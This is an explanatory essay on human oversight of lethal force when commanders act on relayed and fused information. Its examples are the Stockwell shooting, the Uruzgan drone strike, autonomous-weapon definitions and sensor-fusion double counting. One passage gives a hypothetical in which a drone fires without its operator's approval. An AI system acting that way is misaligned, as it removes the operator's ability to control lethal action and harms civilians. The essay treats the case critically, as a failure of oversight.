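# Meaningful human oversight when operators act on relayed and processed information

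## What human oversight needs from the information behind a decision

Human oversight of force means that a person answers for the decision to use it. That person may be a police commander who authorises an armed arrest, an officer who approves a missile strike, or a supervisor who watches a security robot and can halt it. Much of the public argument about oversight is about who gives the order and whether a person has to give it at all. But the people with that authority seldom see the facts for themselves. They rely on radio messages, records and screens, and other people and machines have already processed the information these contain. How much control they have depends partly on what happened to that information before it reached them.

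A London police operation is a simple example of decisions based on relayed information, which in this case passed between people by radio and telephone. On 22 July 2005, Commander Cressida Dick of the Metropolitan Police directed an operation from Room 1600 at New Scotland Yard to catch men who had tried to bomb the transport network the day before. Two weeks earlier, suicide bombers had killed 52 people in the city. Detectives had got the name of one suspect, Hussain Osman, from a gym card in an abandoned rucksack, and had linked him to a flat at 21 Scotia Road, one of nine behind a shared front door. The fullest account of the next hours is *Stockwell One* (2007), the investigation report of the Independent Police Complaints Commission (IPCC), then the police watchdog for England and Wales.

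At 09:33 a man came out of the shared door. The officer watching from a van was urinating and had his camera switched off, though he could not have sent pictures to Room 1600 even with it on. He radioed that it would be worth somebody else having a look. Surveillance officers followed the man onto a bus, and within a few minutes the descriptions in the police record went from "good possible" to "may or may not" to "not identical". Dick was following events through an officer in the room who relayed what the surveillance team told him. The room was so noisy that some staff said they had to shout. At about 09:47 the officer told her that it was their suspect, that the man was off the bus and that he was very jumpy.

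Dick asked for more confirmation and wanted to know, as a percentage, how certain the team was. The surveillance team leader thought the question ridiculous and impossible to answer. He replied that the man had looked like a "good possible" when he glimpsed him at 09:39, and that nobody had had a close look since. He did not add that one of his officers believed the man was not Osman, or that another had been unable to identify him. Dick and others near her heard that the team could not give a percentage but believed it was the suspect, although every entry in the surveillance log in her own operations room described him as unidentified. She ordered armed officers to arrest him before he could enter the Underground. By the time they reached him he was on a train at Stockwell station, where two of them shot him dead at 10:06. He was Jean Charles de Menezes, an unarmed man on his way to work,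 who had nothing to do with terrorism.

### Why commanders depend on relays

Almost everything Dick knew about the man on the bus was mediated information, which reaches the decision-maker through at least one person, record or machine rather than through their own senses. A relay is any person or system that receives a report or an order and passes it on. A group combines many relayed reports into a shared picture, the account of events that several people act on together. Armed forces call its displayed form a common operating picture. The shared picture in Room 1600 was largely spoken, and by ten o'clock it included the claim that the man had been identified as a bomber.

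Psychologists and engineers who study such rooms say the people in them need situation awareness. Mica Endsley, the American engineer who wrote the standard definition, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. Each level depends on the one before. At Stockwell the perception was accurate, though limited, since a man had left the flats and boarded a bus. The error came in understanding, when a possible likeness to Osman was taken as an identification. Given that mistake, it was reasonable to anticipate that a man who had tried to blow up a train the day before was about to board another one.

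Endsley's levels describe one person's awareness, but in a chain of relays different people handle different levels. A surveillance officer perceives, his team leader interprets, and the commander uses that interpretation to anticipate what will happen, often without knowing what the officer observed.

Commanders of a large operation can't simply go and look for themselves. Sonnenwald and Pierce (1998), in *Optimizing Collaboration in Battalion Staff Elements*, studied command staffs in US Army battalions through doctrine, interviews and a simulated battle, and concluded that, increasingly, no single person could acquire all the information that a battle plan requires. Different specialists in different places know about the enemy, the terrain, the weapons and the communications network. The staffs that worked well had what Sonnenwald and Pierce call interwoven situation awareness, meaning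 that each member's understanding partly overlapped with the others' and each knew roughly what the others knew. Frequent two-way talk appeared to help, though the study measured success by the staff members' own judgement of their performance.

Relays can also improve on any single viewpoint, and at Stockwell one could have done so. Of the six surveillance officers who gave investigators a view on the man's likeness to Osman, three had thought him a likeness or a possible match, two had been unable to identify him, and one had believed he was somebody else. None had a good enough look to settle it. Together, their views showed that the police did not know who he was, and a relay that collected them all would have told Dick more than any one of those officers could. The problem is therefore what particular relays drop or add, and replacing them with a single observer would not have solved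 it, as the experience of the officer in the van shows.

### Approving, supervising and stopping

People who say that a human was in control of an action may mean different things. Under approval, the action waits until a person says yes. Under supervision, it goes ahead by itself while a person watches and may object. In either case, the person can stop it only if they have some sign that things are going wrong, enough time to react, and a working line of communication. Dick approved an arrest. At 10:05 the firearms team leader called "State Red", the signal that his officers now had control and were about to intervene, and the shooting followed within about a minute. That left her very little time to learn that she should call it off, whatever power she still had to do so.

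Writers on weapons call a person who must approve each engagement "in the loop" and a person who supervises "on the loop", but the boundary between the two can blur. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a drone that spots an enemy vehicle fifteen seconds before it enters a residential area and asks its operator for permission to fire. The operator is still thinking when the drone, with one second left, fires anyway and kills six noncombatants. The operator was supposed to approve the strike, but because the software was able to fire without an answer, the operator only had less than fifteen seconds to veto it. Trabucco adds that supervision is hard because events can move too fast to follow or so slowly that the mind wanders.

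The US military has begun to plan for humans to supervise AI more and approve its actions less. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, revised US targeting doctrine describes humans as initiating actions now and envisages a future in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well describe practice, but US policy does not require it, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

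The relevant American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), whose definitions many others have borrowed. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is one meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group would be a particular formation of enemy tanks, for example, rather than a model of tank.

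A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if its software finds, tracks and identifies targets, brings them to the operator's attention, ranks those already selected and times the shot, as long as the operator decides what to engage. The operator's choice can therefore rest entirely on what the machine has reported. The same hardware can count as either semi-autonomous or autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril. By some measures the drone can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company says operators still make the final call to engage or abort. The article, published in July 2026, reports that a White House memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

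### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control", which dominates debate about autonomous weapons, comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a short policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36. The group was responding to a 2011 doctrine note in which UK Ministry of Defence officials described an unmanned aircraft that finds a target and reports to a human, who authorises the attack. The officials wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. British ministers were meanwhile promising that weapons would always remain under human control, and Article 36 asked what that promise meant. The group observed that somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, and that this alone is plainly not enough.

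Article 36's proposal has three elements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate knowledge of the target area, why a person or system has suggested a specific object as a target, the mission's objectives, and the immediate and longer-term effects the weapon will have in that place. Second, a human must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 meant these requirements to apply to individual attacks. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* records that people often dropped this qualifier as the phrase "meaningful human control" spread. Governments and scholars have since proposed rival versions.

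Trabucco objects that the information element adds nothing, because the law of armed conflict already obliges attackers to gather the information. This may be right as a point about legal novelty, but the duty is still hard to meet when the information has passed through several people. The British doctrine note shows how easy this difficulty is to overlook. It treats a human-authorised attack as lawful provided the human believed, "based on the information available", that it met the legal requirements, but that passage does not address how good the available information was.

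*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing by Heather Roff with Richard Moyes of Article 36, starts from the premise that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without real awareness of what is going on, is not exercising control. Accepting a machine's output with too little checking is a real danger, which psychologists call automation bias. Dick, by contrast, had command of the operation, was trained for the role, questioned the identification before acting on it, and gave a positive order. Two of Article 36's three elements were arguably in place. A court later convicted the office of the Metropolitan Police Commissioner under health and safety law, and the jury added that it attached no personal culpability to Dick.

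Her case shows that a person can hold full formal authority, use it conscientiously, and still be deciding about a situation that does not exist. The order to keep a bomber off the Underground was sensible, but there was no bomber.

### Four tests for the information

Four questions help identify how a decision came to conflict with the facts. They apply to database records and software alerts as well as to spoken radio messages.

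1. Was the information accurate?
2. Was it current?
3. Was its uncertainty visible to the decision-maker?
4. Could the decision-maker check it, or stop the action, in time?

Roff and Moyes support most of this list. Their conditions for control include accurate information, action while that information is still relevant, and a capacity for timely intervention. They treat uncertainty less directly, noting that people's confidence in information depends on factors such as closeness to the source, the source's past reliability and whether anyone can verify the information.

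The accuracy of information has to be judged as it reaches the people who act on it. The surveillance officers at Stockwell mostly described what they had seen with proper caution, and an inquiry that looked only at their observations would find little wrong. But Dick heard that they believed the man was Osman, and the leader of the firearms team remembered hearing over the radio that it was "definitely our man", which was further from the truth.

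Whether information is current depends on how fast the thing it describes can change. Just Security gives the case of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The report was true when it was made, but by the time the drones arrive the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the original approval extends to hunting them down one by one. At Stockwell, the team leader's "good possible" was also about 20 minutes old when he repeated it to Room 1600, but the man's identity had not changed during the bus ride. The weakness there was the quality of the original glimpse, which the delay did not affect.

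A probability, even when one is available, is not enough to convey uncertainty. Trabucco suggests that an operator may respond differently to a 95 percent probability that a target is hostile than to a 5 percent probability that it is not, though the two are equivalent. The test does not require commanders to wait until they are sure, since waiting could lead to many deaths in a bomb alert. Showing them the doubt is useful because it can change the kind of order they give. The IPCC concluded that when Dick had to order a stop without a firm identification, she should have told the firearms officers not to shoot unless there was an absolute justification.

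Checking and stopping can each rescue a decision that rests on bad information. Dick checked, but her question went through the same officers who had produced the first answer, and the answer she got back left out the dissenting opinions. A useful check needs another route to the facts, such as a live picture or a conversation with the officer who had doubts. Designers can build part of the stopping into a weapon. The Department of Defense requires that a system unable to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must either break off or seek further input from the operator. This requirement guards against delay, but it doesn't help if the target was wrong from the start.

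### The path from observer to effect and back

Information can fail any of these tests at several points on its way to the decision-maker. A person or sensor observes an event, and a relay passes on a report that is usually shorter than the observation. People or software merge that report with others into a shared picture, and logs and databases store parts of it for later use. Police files, for example, stored the photograph of Osman that the surveillance officers compared with a stranger's face. The decision-maker then bases the decision on the version that arrives.

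Orders then pass through intermediaries to the people who carry them out. Dick's order went to a tactical adviser beside her and, over an open telephone line, to the commander on the ground. Both passed it to a second adviser, who radioed the firearms team that "they" wanted the subject stopped from getting on the tube. Someone then reports the order's effect back to the decision-maker, with the same risks as in the earlier reports. While de Menezes was walking into Stockwell station, Dick agreed that the armed surveillance officers already close to him could make the stop. Then the commander on the ground told her that the firearms team had arrived, and she cancelled the instruction. Camera footage later showed that the first firearms officer crossed the ticket barrier one minute and 32 seconds after de Menezes.

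## How a report changes as it passes from observer to decision-maker

People who relay a report rarely repeat it word for word. An observer sees more than he can fit into a radio message, so he reports only a few details. The next person shortens the message further, puts it into his own unit's terms, and often leaves out how sure the observer was. He may also add something that nobody saw but that seems to follow from the report. Most of these changes are useful, because a commander who received everything a surveillance team noticed would have too little time to make decisions. But the person at the end of the chain usually can't tell what was changed.

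Descriptions of Jean Charles de Menezes, who was Brazilian, shifted in this way on the morning he died. According to the IPCC, the officer in the van who first saw him used the police code IC1, which means a white person. A few minutes later, the surveillance team leader compared his complexion to that of a light-skinned North African. The ground commander's account of the first sighting described him as IC2, the code for a southern European appearance. Both officers who shot him described an Asian man, and half an hour after the shooting a police log listed him as "Asian/Pakistani". Several of these people saw him themselves, so the description was not simply passed from one person to the next, but anyone who received only the last version would have pictured a different man from the one first described.

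### Conclusions that travel without their evidence

The most important of these changes is uncertainty absorption, a term the American organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon introduced in *Organizations* (1958). It occurs when someone draws a conclusion from evidence, then passes on the conclusion without the evidence and doubts behind it. For example, a scout who saw dust and two sets of headlights reports "enemy vehicles". His headquarters can believe or disbelieve him, but it can rarely check his conclusion because the report leaves out what he saw.

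March and Simon thought that whoever turns raw observations into an organisation's official facts has already made part of the decision, whatever their rank. They also thought that an organisation's vocabulary encourages this reworking of observations, because people struggle to report what doesn't fit an existing category.

Uncertainty absorption is not always a mistake. A detective who has known a suspect for years may recognise him from his walk, and "that's him" is then more useful to a commander who has never met the suspect than any description the detective could give. But the commander also needs some indication of how sure the detective is, and experts are often reluctant to give one. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* gives one reason, which is that some experts feel an explicit statement of uncertainty would imply more precision than they have. The decision-maker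 must then guess how weak the evidence is. The surveillance team leader at Stockwell, who found it ridiculous to put a percentage on his identification, may have felt something similar. His objection was reasonable, but Dick still needed an answer, and she received his belief without any measure of his doubt.

### Bartlett's chains of readers

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett had already studied what happens when a message passes through several people. In his serial reproduction experiments, published in *Remembering* (1932), one person read a passage and later wrote it down from memory. A second person did the same with that version, and so on along the chain. Bartlett used folk tales, descriptive passages, arguments and drawings. His best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that his English readers found hard to follow.

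As stories passed along chains of readers, they got shorter, and readers dropped what puzzled them or replaced it with something familiar. Names and numbers seldom lasted more than a few reproductions. Descriptions turned into their opposites, events changed places, and some conclusions were reversed. The readers were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

These experiments are better evidence for what kinds of changes occur than for how often those changes occur in an operations room. Bartlett's readers reproduced odd material from memory after a delay, and could not ask the previous person what he meant. A radio operator repeats a message within seconds and can ask for it again.

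Still, one false story from Stockwell resembles those produced by Bartlett's chains, in that something the police did was attributed to the man they were pursuing. A pathologist who reached the station at 13:33 that day wrote in his report, from a spoken briefing, that de Menezes had vaulted over the ticket barrier. Camera footage shows de Menezes walking in calmly, and the IPCC found that he picked up a newspaper and went through the barrier with his travel card. The firearms officers had climbed over it, and the IPCC had no doubt that their entry was the origin of press reports that de Menezes had jumped the barrier while police chased him.

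### What a relay cannot add

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, sets a limit on what any relay can achieve. Let X be the fact that matters, such as whether the man on the bus is Osman. Let Y be the observer's report and Z the version that the relay passes on. Suppose the relay knows nothing about X except what Y tells him, which mathematicians write as X → Y → Z. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

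The letter I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. The formula, called the data processing inequality, means that a relay with no evidence of its own cannot add information about the original event. It loses none if its version keeps everything in the report that bears on the question.

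A relay who has other evidence, such as a second camera, a better photograph or reports from other observers, can improve on what he received. At Stockwell, a relay could have done so by gathering the surveillance officers' differing views. A relay with no other evidence can't, and the same limit applies to software, such as a language model that summarises a patrol report. Processing can still make information easier to use, as when an interpreter translates a report for a commander who doesn't speak the language.

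If a report sounds more certain when it reaches a commander than when it left the observer, the commander can ask whether someone along the way had further evidence. If no one did, the extra certainty has no basis.

### A worked example

Take a report that can only be "hostile" or "harmless", and suppose that it passes through n stages, each of which gets it wrong with probability e. The errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. After any stage the report is correct if it was correct before and the relay passed it on properly, or if it was wrong before and the relay's own mistake happened to put it right. Writing p for the accuracy before a stage, the accuracy after it is

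p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Each stage therefore multiplies the distance between the report's accuracy and a coin toss by 1 − 2e. Starting from a true fact, the accuracy after n stages is

(1 + (1 − 2e)^n)/2

If each stage has an error rate of 5 percent, the report is correct 95 percent of the time after one stage and about 83 percent of the time after four. If hostile and harmless were equally likely initially, the report carries 0.71 bits of information after one stage and 0.34 after four, which is consistent with the data processing inequality.

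A commander who knows only that reports are 83 percent accurate cannot work out how likely a person reported as hostile is to be hostile, because that also depends on what share of people are hostile. Suppose the chain reports on 1,000 people, of whom 20 are hostile and 980 are harmless.

| Stages | Accuracy | People reported "hostile" | Of these, actually hostile | Chance that a "hostile" report is true |
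|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 68 | 19 | 28% |
| 2 | 91% | 111 | 18 | 16% |
| 4 | 83% | 185 | 17 | 9% |
| 10 | 67% | 333 | 13 | 4% |

Most "hostile" reports are wrong even after one stage, because harmless people are so common that mistakes about a small fraction of them produce more reports than all the hostile people do. After four stages, about ten out of eleven are wrong. With more stages, the share that are right falls towards 2 percent, which is the probability the commander would have given of a person being hostile before receiving any report.

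People in real chains can express doubt, whereas this model allows only two words. They can also ask questions or repeat a message back to its sender for confirmation, which catches some errors before they spread. Relays who have heard the same briefing may all misread a report in the same way, but the model treats their mistakes as independent.

The most serious omission is the possibility that errors lean in one direction. Suppose each of four relays turns "harmless" into "hostile" 5 percent of the time but never makes the opposite mistake. The chain then reports every hostile person as hostile, along with about 182 harmless ones, so only about 10 percent of "hostile" reports are true. If each relay instead loses 5 percent of "hostile" reports but never invents one, every "hostile" report that arrives is true, however long the chain, but with four relays about 19 percent of hostile people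 go unreported. A commander who knows that her relays are "95 percent accurate" therefore knows very little about what their reports mean unless she also knows which mistakes they tend to make. At Stockwell and Uruzgan, the mistakes leaned towards seeing a threat.

### Stockwell: a possible likeness becomes a bomber

The wording at Stockwell began to change with the first report of a likeness. Shortly before 09:39 the surveillance team leader checked his photographs and judged the man "possibly identical" to Osman. A colleague heard him say "good possible likeness". According to evidence at the later trial, surveillance officers used the shorthand PIW for "possibly identical with". Within the team that was a reason to keep following someone, but people outside it may well have taken the phrase as a stronger identification.

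At 09:46 the note-taker for Dick's firearms adviser wrote that the man was "not ident" and that the surveillance team would withdraw. None of the surveillance officers mentioned such a message in their evidence. A minute later de Menezes got off the bus in Brixton, walked about 20 metres, and ran back to rejoin the queue while using his phone. Around this time Dick heard "it is him". The officers who saw him in Brixton had not reached that conclusion. One, about ten metres away, thought he resembled the photograph. Another had a split-second view of his face from a passing car and later said he had told his team leader that it was not Osman.

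The word "jumpy" is also hard to trace. An officer had thought de Menezes looked nervous and wary as he walked to the bus, but the IPCC found no evidence that the surveillance team reported nervousness in Brixton or afterwards. Someone may have later repeated the early impression as if it were new, or inferred nervousness from his getting off the bus and back on.

The commander on the ground was listening to the surveillance radio and had no doubt that he had heard a positive identification. The mistaken identification led the police, at about 09:55, to stand down a group of detectives who had been trying to catch up with the bus to question the unidentified man. Questioning him could have corrected the mistake. Dick later said that she had "checked and rechecked" the identification with the officer monitoring the surveillance radio and with the ground commander, but both depended on the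 same radio traffic, which she could not hear herself.

By the time the report reached the firearms team, it no longer expressed any doubt. One of the two officers who fired remembered the same words as his team leader, "definitely our man". The other, whom the IPCC calls Charlie 12, had a patchy radio signal. He heard that firearms units were "moving through" and took this to mean that the team had gone to State Amber, the stage at which an armed intervention might follow, so he concluded that somebody must have identified the suspect. The team leader's evidence at the trial implies that nobody had given the State Amber order, in which case Charlie 12 inferred the identification from an order that was never given.

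The last message came from a surveillance officer on the train, who pointed and shouted "he's here". Surveillance officers said afterwards that they had only been indicating the man they had followed, but the firearms officers believed he was a suicide bomber. They fired at his head from a few centimetres away, and seven bullets hit him.

Dick's order also changed as it was passed down. She wrote in her decision log that the man "must be arrested" before he entered the Underground. The firearms team heard only that he must be stopped from getting on the tube, with no mention of arrest. Dick and her advisers understood "stop" to mean stop and detain, but one firearms officer took it to mean stop the man immediately and at any cost.

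No one can say exactly where "possible" became "definite". The surveillance officers denied that anyone had made a definite identification, the firearms officers were sure they had heard one, and the officer who relayed the team's belief to Dick did not remember the words he had used. Room 1600 had no equipment to record them, though another control room at Scotland Yard did. A prosecutor's review quoted by the European Court of Human Rights in *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016) found "an almost complete absence of any worthwhile contemporaneous records", and noted that some accounts came from people who already knew that something had gone terribly wrong.

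Even the evidence of dissent is uncertain. The officer who had glimpsed the man's face seems to have first written in his log entry that he believed it was Osman, and the word "not" was inserted that evening. Two handwriting experts disagreed about what had happened, and the officer said he could only suppose he had corrected his own mistake. If he had in fact believed it was Osman, the relay to Dick lost less information than the IPCC thought, though it still omitted that a colleague had been unable to identify the man.

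Relay error was not the only cause. The firearms officers came to the operation expecting a bomber. Their commander had described the suspects as "deadly and determined" and "up for it", and prosecutors criticised him for failing to warn the officers that not everyone leaving the flats would be a bomber. Both officers who fired remembered a bulky jacket, but camera footage shows a thin denim one. Prosecutors considered whether the officers were lying but could not prove it. If the officers were honestly mistaken, their expectations shaped what they saw, with no relay involved.

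The police tactics were also poor. Officers planned to stop people at a safe distance from the flats, but no firearms team was in place when de Menezes came out at 09:33. A Special Branch officer said he had asked for one at 05:05, and the IPCC could not establish why it took so long. If police had stopped him during his five-minute walk to the bus, they could have asked him who he was, and the argument about whether he looked like Osman would not have mattered. In 2008, the inquest jury named six factors that contributed to his death. Two concerned communication: the surveillance officers' views did not reach commanders and firearms officers accurately, and the links between the teams had shortcomings. The others included inadequate photographs of Osman and the failure to stop de Menezes before he reached public transport. The jury did not accept that the general difficulty of identifying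 him in the time available had contributed.

### Uruzgan: children become possible children

On the morning of 21 February 2010, US special forces and Afghan troops were carrying out an operation in the village of Khod, in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province. A Predator drone followed two SUVs and a pickup truck along a road in the area. The vehicles were carrying students, shopkeepers, men seeking work in Iran, and families travelling to medical appointments or to see relatives, according to *Under Afghan Skies (1)* on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog, Geographical Imaginations. The Americans thought the passengers were insurgents coming to attack their troops. US helicopters attacked about three hours after the messages about children described below. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

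Information from the drone's camera passed through several people before it reached the officer commanding the troops. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the pictures and typed what they saw into a chat system. At Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, a mission intelligence coordinator read their messages aloud to the drone's pilot and to the sensor operator, who controlled the camera. The pilot radioed an air controller working with the ground unit, and the controller passed the information to the ground commander. The crew in Nevada could see the same video as the screeners, but the ground commander depended on what the crew told his controller.

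Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* traces the wording through the military's investigation file. After the screeners reported a child, the pilot complained, "Why didn't he say possible child?" and asked why they were so quick to call children but not a rifle. At 05:38 the screeners typed that "two children are at the red SUV". The coordinator read this out and added that he had not seen two children. The pilot then told the air controller that the screeners were calling a "possible rifle in the Hilux and two possible children in the SUV", adding the "possible" he had wanted them to use for children.

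The pilot told the investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, that when a screener reported something and the crew were not sure, they would pass it on as a possibility. This is defensible as a general rule, and the coordinator's doubt was real, but the pilot attributed that doubt to the screeners, who had expressed none. The controller could not know that trained analysts had reported two children outright and that a crew looking for weapons had then disagreed with them. If he had heard both views and who held them, he could have asked someone to look again.

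The description weakened further. In the radio transcript, the controller later asks whether the children are toddlers or teenagers, and the crew settle on adolescents of about twelve. The controller replies that a boy of twelve or thirteen with a weapon is just as dangerous. McHale found that by the end the ground commander believed the vehicles contained only armed insurgents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

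McHale put much of the blame on the Predator crew. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* quotes his finding that they "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. "Downplayed" fits the 05:38 exchange better than "ignored", because the pilot did mention children. Some information must also have been lost after it left the crew, since "two possible children" reached the controller but was missing from the ground commander's picture. The US Air Force (2010) also said the investigation had found communication and decision-making problems among ground forces and operations centres as well as its own crew.

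The changes at Stockwell and Uruzgan both made the threat look more real. People in London lost their doubt about a report that a man was dangerous, while those involved at Uruzgan added doubt to a report that children were present. General scepticism would have been a poor remedy, because a ground commander who discounted every report equally would have given even less weight to the report of children.

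The lean most likely came from expectation. Intercepted communications had described insurgents massing for an attack, so the Americans had a reason to read the convoy as part of it. Type Investigations' *Lethal Profiling Afghan Men* (2013) describes them as "trying to get enough to engage" and straining to identify weapons in the vehicles. When the pilot asked whether a man had a weapon, the sensor operator said he couldn't tell yet. People searching for a rifle are likely to treat an unclear shape as an unconfirmed rifle and a report of a child as an obstacle.

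More observers would not necessarily have helped. At around 05:34 the air controller was still insisting that "we really need PID" (positive identification) before anyone could attack. Geographical Imaginations' *Post-Atomic Eyes* reports that the screeners' commander in Florida was worried enough at about this time to take the unusual step of doubling up every position on his team. The extra analysts could watch the video more closely, but their findings still had to go through the coordinator, the pilot and the controller.

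As at Stockwell, the outcome also depended on a tactical decision, not only on the relayed reports. The helicopters attacked a convoy because of what the Americans thought it was about to do. Better reporting would have given the ground commander a reason to wait, but he would still have had to decide whether people who might be insurgents, travelling with people who might be children, were enough of a threat to justify an attack.

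## How separate reports are merged into one shared picture

The Americans at Uruzgan combined the drone crew's reports with intercepted messages, and most shared pictures are built in a similar way. People or software decide which reports concern the same thing, what that thing is, and how much the reports prove together. They can get any of these decisions wrong even if every report is accurate.

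Merging begins with matching reports that concern the same object. On a warship, a radar return, a transponder signal and a message from another ship may all concern one aircraft. Software collects the matching reports into a track, a running record of one object's position and movement, and numbers it so that people can refer to it. If the software combines reports of two aircraft into one track, it attributes one aircraft's features to the other. It can also split reports of one aircraft between two tracks, so that the display shows an aircraft that does not exist. Some records are never compared, as with the unlinked databases that contributed to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

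Someone then gives the track an identity, such as friendly, hostile or civilian, usually based on transponder codes, flight schedules and the object's behaviour. The label may be wrong from the start, as it was when US Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003. It also tends to outlast the evidence for it, because people who look at the track later see the label but not the reasons for it.

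As more reports arrive, the crew has to weigh them and may count the same evidence twice or rely too heavily on weak evidence. The display then reduces the result to a symbol and a few words, so people have to use voice to pass on anything the designers left out. Finally, radio and data links distribute the picture to other units. One ship's mistake reaches the others as a report from a trusted source, while units without a link may receive nothing.

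### The arithmetic of false corroboration

Two reports that agree are stronger evidence than one only if the second adds evidence of its own. False corroboration means treating repeated reports from one source as independent. A small calculation shows how much damage this can do.

Suppose a commander thinks the odds that a vehicle is hostile are 1 to 20, or slightly under 5 percent. A lookout then reports that it is hostile. He makes such a report for half of all hostile vehicles and for a tenth of harmless ones, so his report is five times more probable if the vehicle is hostile than if it is not. This number is the report's likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplies the odds by it:

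new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds that the vehicle is hostile become 5 to 20, which is a probability of 20 percent. If a second lookout with the same record independently reports the same thing, the odds rise to 25 to 20, or about 56 percent.

But suppose the second report is the first lookout's message, which has reached the commander again through another headquarters. Once the first message exists, the copy arrives whether or not the vehicle is hostile. Its likelihood ratio, given the first message, is therefore 1, and the right answer is still 20 percent. The error grows with each repetition:

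| Reports of "hostile" | Probability if all are independent | Probability if all repeat one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 56% | 20% |
| 3 | 86% | 20% |
| 4 | 97% | 20% |

Many real cases lie between the two columns. Two analysts who watch the same blurred video each use their own judgement, but the blur can mislead both. If the second analyst's agreement is only 1.5 times as probable when the vehicle is hostile as when it is not, the two reports together bring the probability that it is hostile to 27 percent.

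Copies are hard to recognise once relays have reworded them. At Stockwell, Dick's second check added little to her first because both drew on the same radio traffic. Conversely, commanders can wrongly dismiss an independent witness's report as a copy. In the example, that would leave the estimate at 20 percent instead of 56, which could be just as dangerous if the vehicle contained a bomb.

### Double counting in sensor networks

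Engineers who build sensor networks call this fault double counting or data incest, because the system combines an estimate with others derived from it. Suppose a radar station estimates a drone's position with a typical error of 10 metres and sends the estimate to a second station. The second station sends it back as part of its own picture, and the first station's software treats it as new. The usual formula for independent measurements then gives an error of 7.1 metres. Once the software has counted the same estimate ten times, the stated error is 3.2 metres, although nobody has observed the drone again.

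The false precision also affects how the software treats new data. If it holds a position with a stated error of 3 metres, it gives little weight to a new measurement 15 metres away and may even assign that measurement to a different aircraft, so double counting can cause a matching error.

One solution is to keep each estimate's provenance, a record of who or what made the observation and who relayed it, so that the software can remove information that two estimates share. Military data links also commonly make one unit responsible for reporting each track. These methods become harder to maintain as a network grows and its connections change. In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published an alternative called covariance intersection, which can combine two estimates even when it is unknown how much they have in common.

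Let a and b be the two estimates, and let A and B be their covariance matrices, which describe how large their errors are and in which directions. The combined estimate c and its covariance P are

P⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

c = P(ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually chooses the value that makes P smallest. The formula for independent estimates adds A⁻¹ and B⁻¹ in full, but this one gives them weights that add up to one, so evidence that both estimates share cannot count twice. Julier and Uhlmann proved that if A and B do not understate the errors in a and b, P does not understate the error in c, whatever the correlation between the errors in a and b.

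Covariance intersection loses precision when the estimates it merges are independent. If the radar station receives its own 10-metre estimate back, the method correctly leaves the error at 10 metres. But it also gives 10 metres if the second estimate is independent and equally accurate, when the correct figure is 7.1 metres. For a single quantity, such as altitude, the method never does better than the more accurate of the two estimates.

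Covariance intersection helps more when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose one radar has an error of 10 metres east to west and 100 metres north to south, and another has the reverse. If their errors are independent, the best combination has an error of about 10 metres in each direction. Covariance intersection gives 14 metres, which is still much less than the 100 metres each radar has in its weak direction.

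The same idea works for the reports of a hostile vehicle. With equal weights, the commander multiplies the square roots of the two likelihood ratios, which gives 5 again and a probability of 20 percent. This is the cautious answer when the commander doesn't know whether the reports are independent. No such formula helps if the two reports are about different objects, and reports made over a voice circuit don't include a covariance matrix.

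### The airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Flight 655 was on its regular route to Dubai when two missiles from the ship destroyed it about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, with comments from his superiors. Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes and could compare them with what the crew remembered.

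The trouble started with matching transponder codes to aircraft. Aircraft transponders answer radio queries with a code, and Flight 655 gave a civilian code throughout. The ship's identification supervisor selected the aircraft on his console as it took off and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. However, the area from which his equipment accepted transponder replies did not follow the aircraft, and stayed over Bandar Abbas until he moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground and attributed it to the airliner.

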